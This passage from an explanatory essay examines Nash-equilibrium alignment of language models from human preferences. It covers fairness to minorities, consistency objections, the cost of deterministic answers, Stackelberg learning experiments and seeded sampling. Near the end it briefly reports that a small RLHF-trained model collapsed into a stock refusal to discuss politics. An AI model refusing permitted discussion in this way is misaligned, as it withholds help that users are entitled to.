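The proof relies on the equilibrium policy winning at least half the time, whether or not that policy is random, so it supports randomising only when no fixed response wins that often. It also assumes that the win rates are known or that there are a great many comparisons from which to estimate them. With 1,000 equally common responses to one prompt, the bound on sampling error becomes useful only after well over a million comparisons for that prompt.

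### Does mixing represent minorities?

A high average utility doesn't protect minorities. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, even though the second leaves half the population worse off. Any claim that randomising respects minority views therefore has to rest on the probabilities the policy assigns to different responses.

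Munos and colleagues believe that the nearly even mixture in their example reflects the diversity of preferences better than a single response would. But when 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium policy never gives the other response. The developer could instead give the two responses 51% and 49% of the time. This policy is not an equilibrium, because always giving the majority's choice would beat it 50.5% of the time.

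When the equilibrium does mix, its probabilities don't match the group sizes, as the unequal shares of B and C showed. A proportional rule could pick a person at random and give their favourite. In the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, this would produce A, B and C in those proportions, and "Always A" would beat that policy 53% of the time.

The example with three types shows the same mismatch. If fewer people belong to type 1, which prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, $y_2$ becomes more likely.

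Randomising also doesn't match responses to the people who want them. Everyone gets B 20% of the time, whether or not it is their favourite.

In general, a method that uses only pairwise preferences can't give proportional answers, because pairwise preferences don't determine first choices. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is tied, and B is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every vote is still tied, but now B is the favourite of half the population and A is nobody's.

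### Matching a target distribution

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, pairwise votes contain enough information to determine a natural target, which gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. With two responses and a vote of 51% to 49%, the target probabilities are 51% and 49%. Shi and colleagues take this target, which they call the preference-matching policy, from earlier work by Xiao and others. They ask whether changing the game's payoff could make this policy the equilibrium.

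For a target $\pi^*$ that gives all $n$ responses positive probability, they require the payoff to meet these conditions:

- When both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant $C$.
- When they give different responses $y_i$ and $y_j$, the payoff is a smooth function $f(\pi^*_i/\pi^*_j)$.
- $C$ and $f$ are the same for every target and every $n$.
- The target is the only equilibrium policy for the first player.

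The second condition reflects what developers can learn from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the win rate of $y_i$ over $y_j$ is $\pi^*_i/(\pi^*_i + \pi^*_j)$, which depends only on the ratio of $\pi^*_i$ to $\pi^*_j$. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff meets all four conditions, which rules out every smooth function $\Psi$ of the win probability.

The proof uses the fact that, if the target is the only equilibrium policy, it must get the same payoff against every opposing response. This can hold for every target only if $f$ has one of a few simple forms. Some of these forms work only if the payoff depends on $n$. The rest give every pair of responses the same payoff, which makes every policy an equilibrium.

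Allowing the payoff to depend on $n$, the number of possible responses, solves the mathematical problem. The first player receives $n - 1$ when both players give the same response, and $-\pi^*_j/\pi^*_i$ when the first player gives $y_i$ and the opponent gives a different response $y_j$. Against an opponent who always gives $y_j$, the target policy's other responses contribute $-(n-1)\pi^*_j$ to its average payoff and $y_j$ contributes $(n-1)\pi^*_j$, so the average is zero for every $j$. But for a language model $n$ is extremely large and unknown, so Shi and colleagues don't consider this payoff practical.

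The theorem applies to the payoffs of a game, not to every training method. RLHF reaches the target when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reference policy is uniform and $\tau = 1$. The earlier example, where 60% preferred A to B, met these conditions, so RLHF gave A exactly 60% of the time.

Halpern and colleagues describe a different approach for populations that no single reward can represent. The developer fits several reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed pairwise preferences. The developer then trains a policy on each and picks one at random for each response. In the population split 40%, 30% and 30%, three rewards with those weights would give each group's favourite in proportion to the group's size. Halpern and colleagues think such mixtures could be especially valuable in creative work, where aligned models tend to repeat a small set of outputs.

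### What averages hide

Horwitz and colleagues criticise NLHF because a response that half the population loves and the other half hates can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. NLHF's payoff averages over annotators and over the opponent's responses, so a policy that occasionally produces something terrible can score as well as one that never does.

Collecting more of the usual data, with one comparison per person, would not fix this. According to Halpern and colleagues, such data can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under mild assumptions about the structure of preferences.

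Horwitz and colleagues propose risk-sensitive preference games, which replace the average win rate with a measure $\mathcal{R}$ that gives bad outcomes more weight. One such measure is conditional value at risk, the average over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. If the measure applies to the opponent's responses, the equilibrium becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{R}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]}{\tau}\right).$$

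Developers can also apply a risk measure to groups of annotators, to prompts or to the responses sampled for training. Only risk measures applied to opponents or annotator groups change the equilibrium for a given prompt.

Making a policy cautious about its opponents can remove its randomness altogether. In the extreme case, each response is scored by its win rate against the response that most often beats it, however rare that opposing response is. In the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, A scores highest. If the reference policy gives each response equally often and $\tau = 0.01$, the resulting policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time, although "always C" beats it about 60% of the time. A developer who uses this measure loses the guarantee that no alternative policy wins on average.

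Caution about annotator groups addresses the original criticism more directly, because it gives more weight to the groups that a response serves worst, but it requires data that identify those groups. Horwitz and colleagues report that their risk-adjusted policies had no statistically significant drop in average win rate, and that win rates on safety improved consistently across opponents and categories of harm held out of training. These measures still rely on annotators' choices, so they can't detect a harm that annotators in every group miss.

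## What are the objections from consistency and reliability?

Critics object that an equilibrium policy can answer the same question differently each time. This matters most when the answer decides something about a person or is an unchecked step in a long task, and less when only the wording changes. Deterministic policies have some of the same faults, since deployed models already change their answers when users reword a question, and sometimes when users repeat it exactly.

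Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) propose an alternative to NLHF in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. They object briefly that the randomness of NLHF's equilibrium "can be undesirable in applications where consistency and reliability are critical", and that an even mixture of three answers may not suit applications that need a decisive output. They give no measurement or example of harm with either remark. They don't object to all variety, since their own method offers a different response when a user rejects the first one.

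### Four separate complaints

The simplest objection is that a person who asks the same question twice can get different answers. In the population split 40%, 30% and 30%, asking the equilibrium policy the same question in two new conversations produces different responses 64% of the time. If the user asks again in the same conversation, the first answer becomes part of the new prompt, and the policy can respond to that prompt with different probabilities. A model could therefore stick to its answer throughout one conversation and contradict it in the next.

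Another complaint is that two people in the same position get different treatment. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, imagine an airline's AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a booking database. It receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. A customer who asks once and is refused has a grievance if someone else with the same request gets the refund, though the customer may never find out. The airline's rules presumably settle whether the refund is due, so some of these decisions are wrong. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can treat people unequally without making a mistake of that kind.

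Random answers also make a system harder to test. A tester can see how a deterministic policy answers a prompt by running it once, but a stochastic policy may answer differently each time. If it gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one at least once. Complaints are also harder to investigate, because running the prompt again may not reproduce the answer.

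Finally, an early random choice can change the whole course of a long task. If an agent makes ten choices and two runs have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they have only about a 35% chance of agreeing on all ten. A single agent can adapt its later choices to its earlier ones, but agents working separately can't adapt to each other's. If two of them each pick a date format at random, their formats will often clash, even though any format would have worked if both had used it.

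### Different words or different answers

The agreement rate depends on what counts as the same response. Suppose a policy always recommends A but samples from 100 equally likely phrasings. Two draws will always agree in substance but match word for word only 1% of the time. A person asking for advice will rarely mind this variation, although a program that requires an exact phrase might fail.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured a similar distinction by giving agents the same tasks repeatedly. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency score of 0.87. The arguments they gave those tools, such as a search term or a date, varied more, with an average score of 0.69. Agents succeeded 90.2% of the time in conditions where their choice and order of tools were highly consistent, compared with 61.2% where consistency was low. Variation in the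 arguments was not significantly related to success.

This suggests that much of the variation is harmless, since two search terms can lead to the same page. But an average over many tasks can hide cases where changing only an argument matters, such as when an agent refunds $50 on one run and $500 on the next.

### How researchers measure consistency

Rabanser and colleagues score whether an agent reliably succeeds or reliably fails. If it succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its outcome consistency is

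$$C = (2p - 1)^2.$$

The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, two runs have the same outcome with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and the score is twice that probability minus one. An agent that approves a valid refund 60% of the time scores only 0.04, although two of its runs agree 52% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues estimate $p$ from five runs, which tends to make agents look more consistent than they are. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

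They also compare the steps an agent takes. Suppose one run searches, reads and then writes, while another reads, searches and then writes. The action frequencies are identical, so the measure that compares frequencies gives a perfect score. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the measure that counts edits gives one third.

The experiment covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, with the temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose.

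Outcome consistency doesn't measure the variation in an equilibrium policy. If A, B and C all count as successes, a policy that mixes them gets a perfect score, although the mixing would show up in the agreement rate.

A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models on 200 questions, for 8,000 runs. Consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers, but on the hardest questions 52 of 61 consistent cases were wrong. The study counted a question as hard if the models averaged less than 40% on it, so a high error rate was likely from the start. Even so, the result shows why agreement across runs can't replace checking an answer.

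Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable. Developers who use an agent to generate code want identical inputs to give identical outputs, but a brainstorming tool that always produces the same ideas is a poor one.

### When consistency costs nothing

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, measures inconsistency as the average distance between two independent draws from a policy. If the distance is 0 for matching responses and 1 for different ones, this is one minus the agreement rate. He points out that a policy can be consistent without doing worse on its objective whenever at least one of the best policies is deterministic. This is always true when the goal is to maximise average utility, because randomising can't beat always making the best single choice.

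Robust optimisation, which maximises the worst result over a range of possible situations, can conflict with consistency because it sometimes favours random outputs. Suppose a developer knows only that between 40% and 60% of people prefer X to Y. Always choosing X could satisfy as few as 40% of people, and so could always choosing Y, but a coin flip satisfies 50% on average whatever the true figure. If a survey then shows that 55% prefer X, the conflict disappears, because always choosing X satisfies more people than the coin flip.

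The preference game is also a worst-case problem, with rival policies in place of the unknown percentage. If there is a Condorcet winner, a policy can always give that answer without lowering its worst-case win rate. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, any fixed answer has a lower worst-case win rate than the best randomised policy. A better survey can't remove this conflict, because it comes from the preferences themselves.

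### Fair chances and fair results

A lottery can be fair before the draw, because it gives everyone a reasonable chance, and still produce a result that is bad for some people. Blair and Larson (2025) apply different standards before and after the draw in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They want to generate a statement that reflects a group's conflicting opinions.

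For a random statement, Blair and Larson use the ex-ante core. A lottery over statements is in the core if no subgroup could do better with its own share of the probability. A subgroup with 40% of the people, for example, controls 40% of the probability and gets nothing from the rest. It does better if it can use that share to give every member at least as much expected utility as the lottery does, and at least one member more. For a single fixed statement, they instead maximise the utility of the person the statement suits least.

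Suppose six people want X and four want Y. Each gets a utility of 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other, and everyone gets 0.45 from a compromise, Z.

| Policy | Expected utility of the six | Expected utility of the four | Lowest utility after the draw | In the ex-ante core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| X 60%, Y 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Always Z | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | No |

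"Always X" fails because the four could put their 40% of the probability on Y and get 0.4 each. "Always Z" fails because the six could put their 60% on X and get 0.6 each. The lottery passes, but whichever statement it produces gives some people nothing, while Z gives everyone at least 0.45.

The NLHF equilibrium meets neither standard here, because it always gives X, the Condorcet winner. In the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, the equilibrium randomises, but the 30% who rank B first get it only 20% of the time. They could do better by putting their own 30% share of the probability on B if they valued their second choice at less than a quarter of their favourite and their last choice at nothing. An argument that some lottery is fair therefore doesn't by itself support the NLHF equilibrium.

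Randomising can also make treatment fairer between groups but less fair between individuals. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into low, medium and high scores. Approving only high scorers gives two social groups average benefits of 1 and 2, and also approving medium scorers raises these to 4 and 3. If the lender approves each medium scorer with probability one half, both groups have an expected average of 2.5. With many applicants, their actual averages will also be nearly equal. But two medium scorers with identical applications can get opposite decisions.

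In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) measured fairness by the gap between groups' average utilities. In a standard dataset of German loan applicants, they found that random policies achieved more equality than fixed score thresholds for the same expected profit. A lender's interests can conflict with those of applicants, however, and that conflict may not arise when a model gives advice.

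### Treating like cases alike

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that a lottery can be fair when several people have equal claims to something that only some can have, because it gives everyone's claim some weight. Similarly, the United States distributes some immigrant visas by lottery because far more people qualify than there are visas. But text isn't scarce, since giving one user an answer doesn't stop the next user from getting it too. Broome's argument therefore supports a lottery for the last hospital appointment much better than a lottery over medical advice.

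Ronald Dworkin discussed a case closer to a divided public in *Law's Empire* (1986), in which a legislature settles a dispute over abortion by banning it for women born in even years and allowing it for women born in odd years. Dworkin thought most people would reject such a law because a state should apply one coherent set of principles to everyone. They would reject it even though it gives each side some of what it wants, which could seem fairer than giving the majority everything. He accepted arbitrary compromises on matters such as zoning. If the same distinction applies to language models, randomising is harder to defend on questions of rights than on matters of taste or convenience.

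The law in many countries also lets people challenge an official decision that treats similar cases differently without good reason. A legislature can authorise a lottery, as with the visas, but a public body that adopted a stochastic policy without such authority would struggle to explain a particular result, because the only difference between a successful applicant and an unsuccessful one might be the random draw.

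Defenders of randomising can reply that a fixed answer to a divided public is arbitrary too. In the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, "always A" gives 30% of people their last choice every time, although a majority prefers C to A. The equilibrium spreads the disappointment more widely but doesn't reduce it:

| Policy | People who get their first choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
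| Always A | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Equilibrium | 34% | 32% | 34% |

Spreading disappointment may matter more when the same system serves a whole society. In a 2022 paper on algorithmic decisions, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that one arbitrary decision isn't necessarily a moral wrong, but that a widely used algorithm can shut the same people out of opportunities everywhere. They suggested randomness as a possible remedy. However, people can know a fixed rule in advance, plan around it and campaign to change it. A developer can publish the probabilities of a lottery, but individuals still won't know what to expect.

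### What users make of inconsistent answers

Users may treat inconsistency as a sign that a model is unreliable. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) reports a small user study that showed people ten responses to the same prompt. Five participants used the responses to answer a question about who invented the lightbulb. One said that having ten outputs gave "a little bit more confirmation", and another said that disagreement among the outputs would reduce their trust.

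In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model. Participants agreed with the model's wrong answers 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and their accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.3%. Visible inconsistency seems to have made some people more careful.

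The evidence applies only indirectly to randomised policies. Kim and colleagues studied contradictions within one response, not different responses to repeated requests. They also didn't assign the contradictions at random. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain one, so other features of those questions may explain part of the effect. Neither study had people ask a question, receive one answer and get a different one later.

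Scepticism is useful when a model contradicts itself about a fact. But if its answers vary because the public is divided, users may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the answer. Someone who asks only once won't see the variation, and someone who asks twice and happens to get the same answer might think this confirms that it is the only reasonable one.

### Deterministic policies vary in practice

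Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4, while $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives 1010. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that higher precision reduces such differences but cannot rule them out.

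*LLM-42* (2026) attributes the changing order of additions to dynamic batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together for speed. The size of the batch affects how the chips divide up their sums, which changes the order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports a similar analysis by He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They argue that the calculation is often perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a user's request can land in a different batch each time. Other people's requests can therefore affect the answer.

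Most of these differences have no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that all the later text can then diverge. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect in requests decoded alone and in batches. Rabanser and colleagues measured their low consistency scores under these conditions, with sampling switched off where possible.

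Numerical noise weakens any claim that a deterministic policy guarantees reproducible behaviour, but it doesn't justify adding more variation. The noise is a side effect that engineers can remove by making the calculation independent of the batch, though this usually slows the calculation. It also doesn't produce outputs in the equilibrium's proportions, so it brings none of the benefits that supporters claim for the mixture.

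Differences in wording create a larger problem for equal treatment than randomness does. Two customers with the same claim will rarely type the same sentence, so even a deterministic policy can treat them differently. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote each task in five ways without changing its meaning, and found that many models remained sensitive to the wording. They measured changes in accuracy, so they could have missed cases where a model gave a different answer of equal quality. Treating like cases alike therefore requires a model to recognise that they are alike, which removing randomness doesn't achieve.

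### Asking a model to randomise

Models are poor at following instructions to randomise. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45% and "0" otherwise. In 100 separate requests, it answered "1" twice. As they raised the requested probability from zero to one, the answers switched abruptly from nearly all "0" to nearly all "1" at about one half. Raising the temperature to 2 had almost no effect, and seven other models behaved the same way.

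The models could often work out the right probabilities but failed to follow them when choosing. In one test, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and earlier evidence favoured gene B over gene A by three to two. All five models concluded that they should choose A 40% of the time, then almost always chose B.

Asking for several answers in one request brought the overall proportions closer to the target, but the answers weren't independent. The second answer tended to compensate for the first. When Yang and Zhang requested ten answers with a 15% chance of "1" each, most models usually gave exactly one "1". Independent draws would produce exactly one only about 35% of the time.

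A model may still be able to learn an equilibrium policy despite these failures. Yang and Zhang asked models to reproduce a target probability given in a prompt. NLHF instead trains the probabilities into the network, and the sampling program makes the random choice. The model in the earlier colour experiment learned to mix in this way without being told to.

The results show that developers can't rely on a prompt to produce a lottery. If the network makes one answer a million times as likely as another, sampling at a temperature of 2 still leaves it a thousand times as likely. Yang and Zhang report that some models did produce the requested proportions when told to write code that draws a random number. They suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with a single correct answer discourages varied outputs. If so, a model trained towards an equilibrium might lose its mixture in a later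 round of such training.

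## Can the policy be made deterministic, and what does that cost?

A developer can make any policy deterministic by choosing one response for each prompt. If the prompt has a Condorcet winner, choosing it doesn't lower the worst-case win rate. If there is no Condorcet winner and no responses tie, the worst-case win rate falls, by 10 percentage points in the population split 40%, 30% and 30%. The most probable response isn't always the best one to choose, and greedy decoding may find neither. Stackelberg learning trains a model to choose a good response and to offer a different one on request. Other remedies are to keep the result of the random draw fixed, show several answers or use each person's own preferences, but researchers have hardly tested these on language models.

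### The price of a fixed answer

The table compares policies for the population of 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Worst-case win rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 40% (equilibrium) | 50% | 36% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 48% | 44% |
| 80%, 20%, 0% | 46% | 68% |
| 70%, 10%, 20% (even blend of the equilibrium and "always A") | 45% | 54% |
| 83%, 17%, 0% | 45% | 72% |
| 100%, 0%, 0% ("always A") | 40% | 100% |

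The even blend loses most often to C. The equilibrium wins 50% of the time against C and "always A" wins 40%, so the blend wins 45%. The blend's agreement rate is $0.7^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.54$.

Blending is an inefficient way to make the policy more consistent. C beats "always A", and B beats C, so adding a little B protects the policy better than adding a mixture of B and C. A policy of 80% A and 20% B wins $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.46$ of the time against C, and also 0.46 against A. It has both a higher agreement rate and a higher worst-case win rate than the even blend. Apart from the blend, every row in the table has the highest agreement rate possible at its worst-case win rate. Giving up the first four points of worst-case win rate raises agreement by 32 points, and giving up another six raises it by 32 more.

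With more groups, fixing the answer can lower the worst-case win rate much more. Suppose ten equal groups rank ten responses in the same circular order, each starting from a different place. Then 90% of people prefer each response to the next one round the circle. Any fixed answer has a worst-case win rate of 10%, compared with 50% for an even mixture of all ten.

### Choosing which answer to fix

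Always giving the equilibrium's most probable response makes the policy deterministic, but can miss the response with the best worst-case win rate. In the example, A and C tie at 40%, but "always A" has a worst-case win rate of 40% and "always C" only 30%, because B beats C by 70% to 30%. If 72% of people preferred A to B, instead of 70%, C would become the most probable response, at 42%, although both worst-case win rates would be unchanged.

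The equilibrium probabilities are a poor guide to choosing a single response, because each response's probability depends on how it offsets the weaknesses of others in the mixture. C is included because it beats A, but that doesn't help a policy that only gives C. A developer who wants one answer should look for the response whose worst defeat is by the smallest margin, which voting theorists call the minimax or Simpson-Kramer rule. This rule can select a response that loses to every other one. In the earlier example, where A, B and C form a cycle with majorities of 65% and D loses to each of them by 52% to 48%, it selects D. Applying the rule only within the Smith set avoids this.

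Greedy decoding is a worse shortcut because it can miss the most probable response. Blair and Larson show how to turn a lottery over complete texts into a token-by-token policy. The probability of each next token is the total probability of all texts that begin with the tokens so far and continue with that one, divided by the total for all texts that begin with the tokens so far. Sampling from this policy reproduces the lottery exactly. But greedy decoding picks the token with the largest total at each step, even if that total is split among several responses that are each less likely than the most probable one.

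For instance, suppose 72% of people prefer B to C and the other two majorities stay at 70% and 60%. The equilibrium policy returns A, B and C about 42%, 19% and 38% of the time. If A begins with "Yes" and both B and C begin with "No", greedy decoding starts with "No", which has a total probability of 58%, and then produces C. It misses A, the most probable response, and returns one whose worst-case win rate is 28%, against B.

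A developer can avoid this problem by working with whole responses. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies the earlier idea of solving the game over a sample of responses, using up to 64 per prompt. This gives each sampled response an explicit probability. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of questions with human ratings, the method raised the win rate against the dataset's reference answers from 44.1% to 68.8%, with another language model as judge.

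The developer could also use the 2,016 pairwise comparisons among 64 responses to find the one whose worst defeat is narrowest, and return it instead of drawing at random. Hosseini and colleagues don't test this. The developer would also have to store the choice, since a new sample of 64 could produce a different answer. Their theorem can extend the protection to rivals outside the sample, but it requires more samples than one divided by the smallest probability the model gives any response, which is infeasible for ordinary text.

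### A Leader and a Follower

Pásztor and colleagues change the game so that its solution can be deterministic. In Stackelberg learning, a policy called the Leader answers the prompt. A second policy, the Follower, sees both the prompt and that answer, and tries to give a response that people prefer. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets where one firm commits itself before its rival. Writing $\pi$ for the Leader and $\omega$ for the Follower, the objective for one prompt is

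$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid y)}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] + \tau_F\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(\cdot \mid y)\,\|\,\omega_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y)\big)\Big] - \tau_L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each player has its own reference policy and penalty weight. Without the penalties, the Follower simply gives the response that beats the Leader's answer by most:

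| Leader's answer | Follower's reply | How often the Leader wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 40% |
| B | A | 30% |
| C | B | 30% |

The Leader therefore always answers A. Randomising can't help, because the Follower sees the sampled answer before replying, so a mixture's win rate is only the weighted average of those in the last column. The NLHF equilibrium mixture would win 34% of the time. In many Stackelberg games, however, the second player sees only the first player's probabilities, and a Leader in that position could guarantee a 50% win rate by mixing.

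Without penalties there is always a deterministic solution, since the Leader can pick an answer with the highest value in the last column. There may be other solutions too. If the three groups were equal in size, every answer would win a third of the time, and the Leader could choose any of them or any mixture. The Leader is again following the minimax rule, so it also picks D in the example with four responses.

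Pásztor and colleagues prove that positive penalties leave exactly one solution, provided the Leader's reference policy gives every response some probability. The Follower's probabilities are proportional to $\omega_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid y)\,e^{P(y' \succ y)/\tau_F}$. Substituting this into the objective gives each of the Leader's answers a fixed value,

$$V(y) = -\tau_F \log \sum_{y'} \omega_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid y)\, e^{-P(y \succ y')/\tau_F},$$

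and the Leader's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{V(y)/\tau_L}$. (Their proof leaves the Follower's penalty out of this value, but restoring it doesn't affect uniqueness.) The penalties that make the solution unique also make it random. With even reference policies and both weights at 0.1, the Leader gives A only 53% of the time. At 0.01 it gives A 99.99% of the time.

### Training at two speeds

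Each training step adjusts the Leader to raise the objective and the Follower to lower it. The Follower takes larger steps, by a factor $\kappa$, so it can keep up with the Leader's current answers and the Leader learns from a Follower that already replies well to them.

For language models, one network plays both roles. The Leader receives only the user's prompt, while the Follower also receives the Leader's answer and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" A judge compares the two responses, and the update makes each role's response more likely when it wins, with $\kappa$ weighting the Follower's part. Each prompt needs two responses, which is about as much work as in other methods that train on fresh comparisons.

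The convergence guarantee applies to the average of all past policies, not the latest one, so the method has the same storage problem as older NLHF methods. The guarantee also assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for each response, which a network doesn't do.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments used HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Pásztor and colleagues trained one reward model for each quality and treated the five models as voters, so $P(y \succ y')$ was the share of them that scored $y$ above $y'$. Simpler responses scored higher on complexity, and shorter ones scored higher on verbosity. When they compared 20 responses per prompt, 57% of prompts had at least one cycle. They don't report how many of those prompts also lacked a Condorcet winner.

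They trained models of three sizes from the Qwen2.5 family with RLHF, Nash-MD-PG and Stackelberg learning. The table gives win rates according to the same five-voter judge used in training. "Follower" means the model's second answer, in which it tries to improve on its first.

| Size | Policy | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | Nash-MD-PG | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
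| | Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| | Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | Nash-MD-PG | 79.1% | 80.3% | – |
| | Leader | 70.7% | 69.0% | 37.7% |
| | Follower | 81.3% | 82.5% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | Nash-MD-PG | 80.1% | 82.7% | – |
| | Leader | 68.1% | 66.2% | 36.2% |
| | Follower | 82.1% | 79.9% | 49.3% |

Pásztor and colleagues conclude that the Leader performs about as well as the approximate Nash policy and that the Follower does better, but this holds only for the smallest model. With the two larger models, the Leader clearly loses to Nash-MD-PG, and the Follower only ties with it despite having a second attempt.

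Determinism probably does not explain the Leader's losses. Any response that an unregularised equilibrium uses wins exactly half the time against that equilibrium, so a Leader that had learned to give such a response should tie. Unfinished training is a likelier explanation. The 3-billion-weight Leader was still improving when training stopped, and the researchers suggest that a smaller $\kappa$ might narrow the gap. At 1.5 billion weights, reducing $\kappa$ from 5 to 1 raised the Leader's win rate against the starting model from 72% to 85%, but it did so through short, empty replies asking for more information, which score well because the judge rewards brevity and simplicity.

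The Follower's skill seems to come from training. In the smallest models, its revisions beat Nash-MD-PG's answers 60.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the Nash-MD-PG model to improve its own answers, those revisions won only 49.3% of the time.

A larger run started from an 8-billion-weight Llama model that its developers had fine-tuned on example answers, and a 70-billion-weight critic judged answers during training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate corrected for length rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. A DPO model trained from the same starting point scored 33.4%. Without the correction, the DPO model was ahead, at 40.2% against 34.5% for the Follower. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the Leader scored 71.7%, compared with 67.5% for the starting model. The Follower scored 61.9%, but the starting model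 scored 59.9% when it also had to improve an earlier answer, so training didn't cause the drop. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may be the cause. This run had no Nash-trained model for comparison.

These experiments don't establish that Stackelberg learning makes a language model consistent, because none of them measures how often the Leader repeats its answer. Repetition alone is also worth little, as the RLHF model with 0.5 billion weights showed when it collapsed into a stock refusal to discuss politics.

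### Asking for another answer

In the example, the Follower replies to A with C, to C with B and to B with A. A user who keeps asking for something better therefore moves around the whole cycle. Variety returns, but only on request and in a fixed order. This finds people's favourites faster than drawing repeatedly from the equilibrium:

| Answers seen | Favourite has appeared, equilibrium draws | Favourite has appeared, Leader then Follower |
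|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 40% |
| 2 | 56% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 100% |

The Follower improves the answer for the population as a whole, but the new answer may not suit the person asking. For example, replacing A with C pleases 60% of people and gives the other 40% their last choice.

Pásztor and colleagues tested a version of this with simulated users. One of the five reward models simulated the user by choosing the best of several answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the starting model got the same number of attempts. As the number of answers rose from one to five, Stackelberg learning's average win rate rose from 73.8% to 76.5%, while Nash-MD-PG's fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. Stackelberg learning's gains were in coherence, correctness and helpfulness. The reward models that simulated users were also used to supervise training.

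### One seed per prompt

A sampling program generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and normally uses a new seed for each request. The operator could instead calculate the seed from the prompt. Identical prompts would then get the same answer, apart from numerical noise. This would address the complaints that one person asking twice, or two people using the same prompt, can get different answers. It would also let a tester reproduce an answer.

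The closest tests involve classifiers, programs that output yes or no, such as spam filters. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) start with a classifier that outputs yes for an input $x$ with probability $f(x)$. Their method hashes each input, turning it into a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and outputs yes if $f(x)$ is at least that number. If $f(x)$ is 0.51 for every input, always choosing the likelier answer gives yes every time, while hashing gives yes for about 51% of inputs.

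Cotter and colleagues prove that hashing keeps such overall rates close to the original, as long as no single input makes up much of the traffic. They tested it on six datasets. On law-school data, hashing changed a measure of fairness between groups by 0.03, compared with 0.11 for always taking the likelier answer. The difference between the two methods was smaller on the other datasets, and hashing did slightly worse on criminal-justice data.

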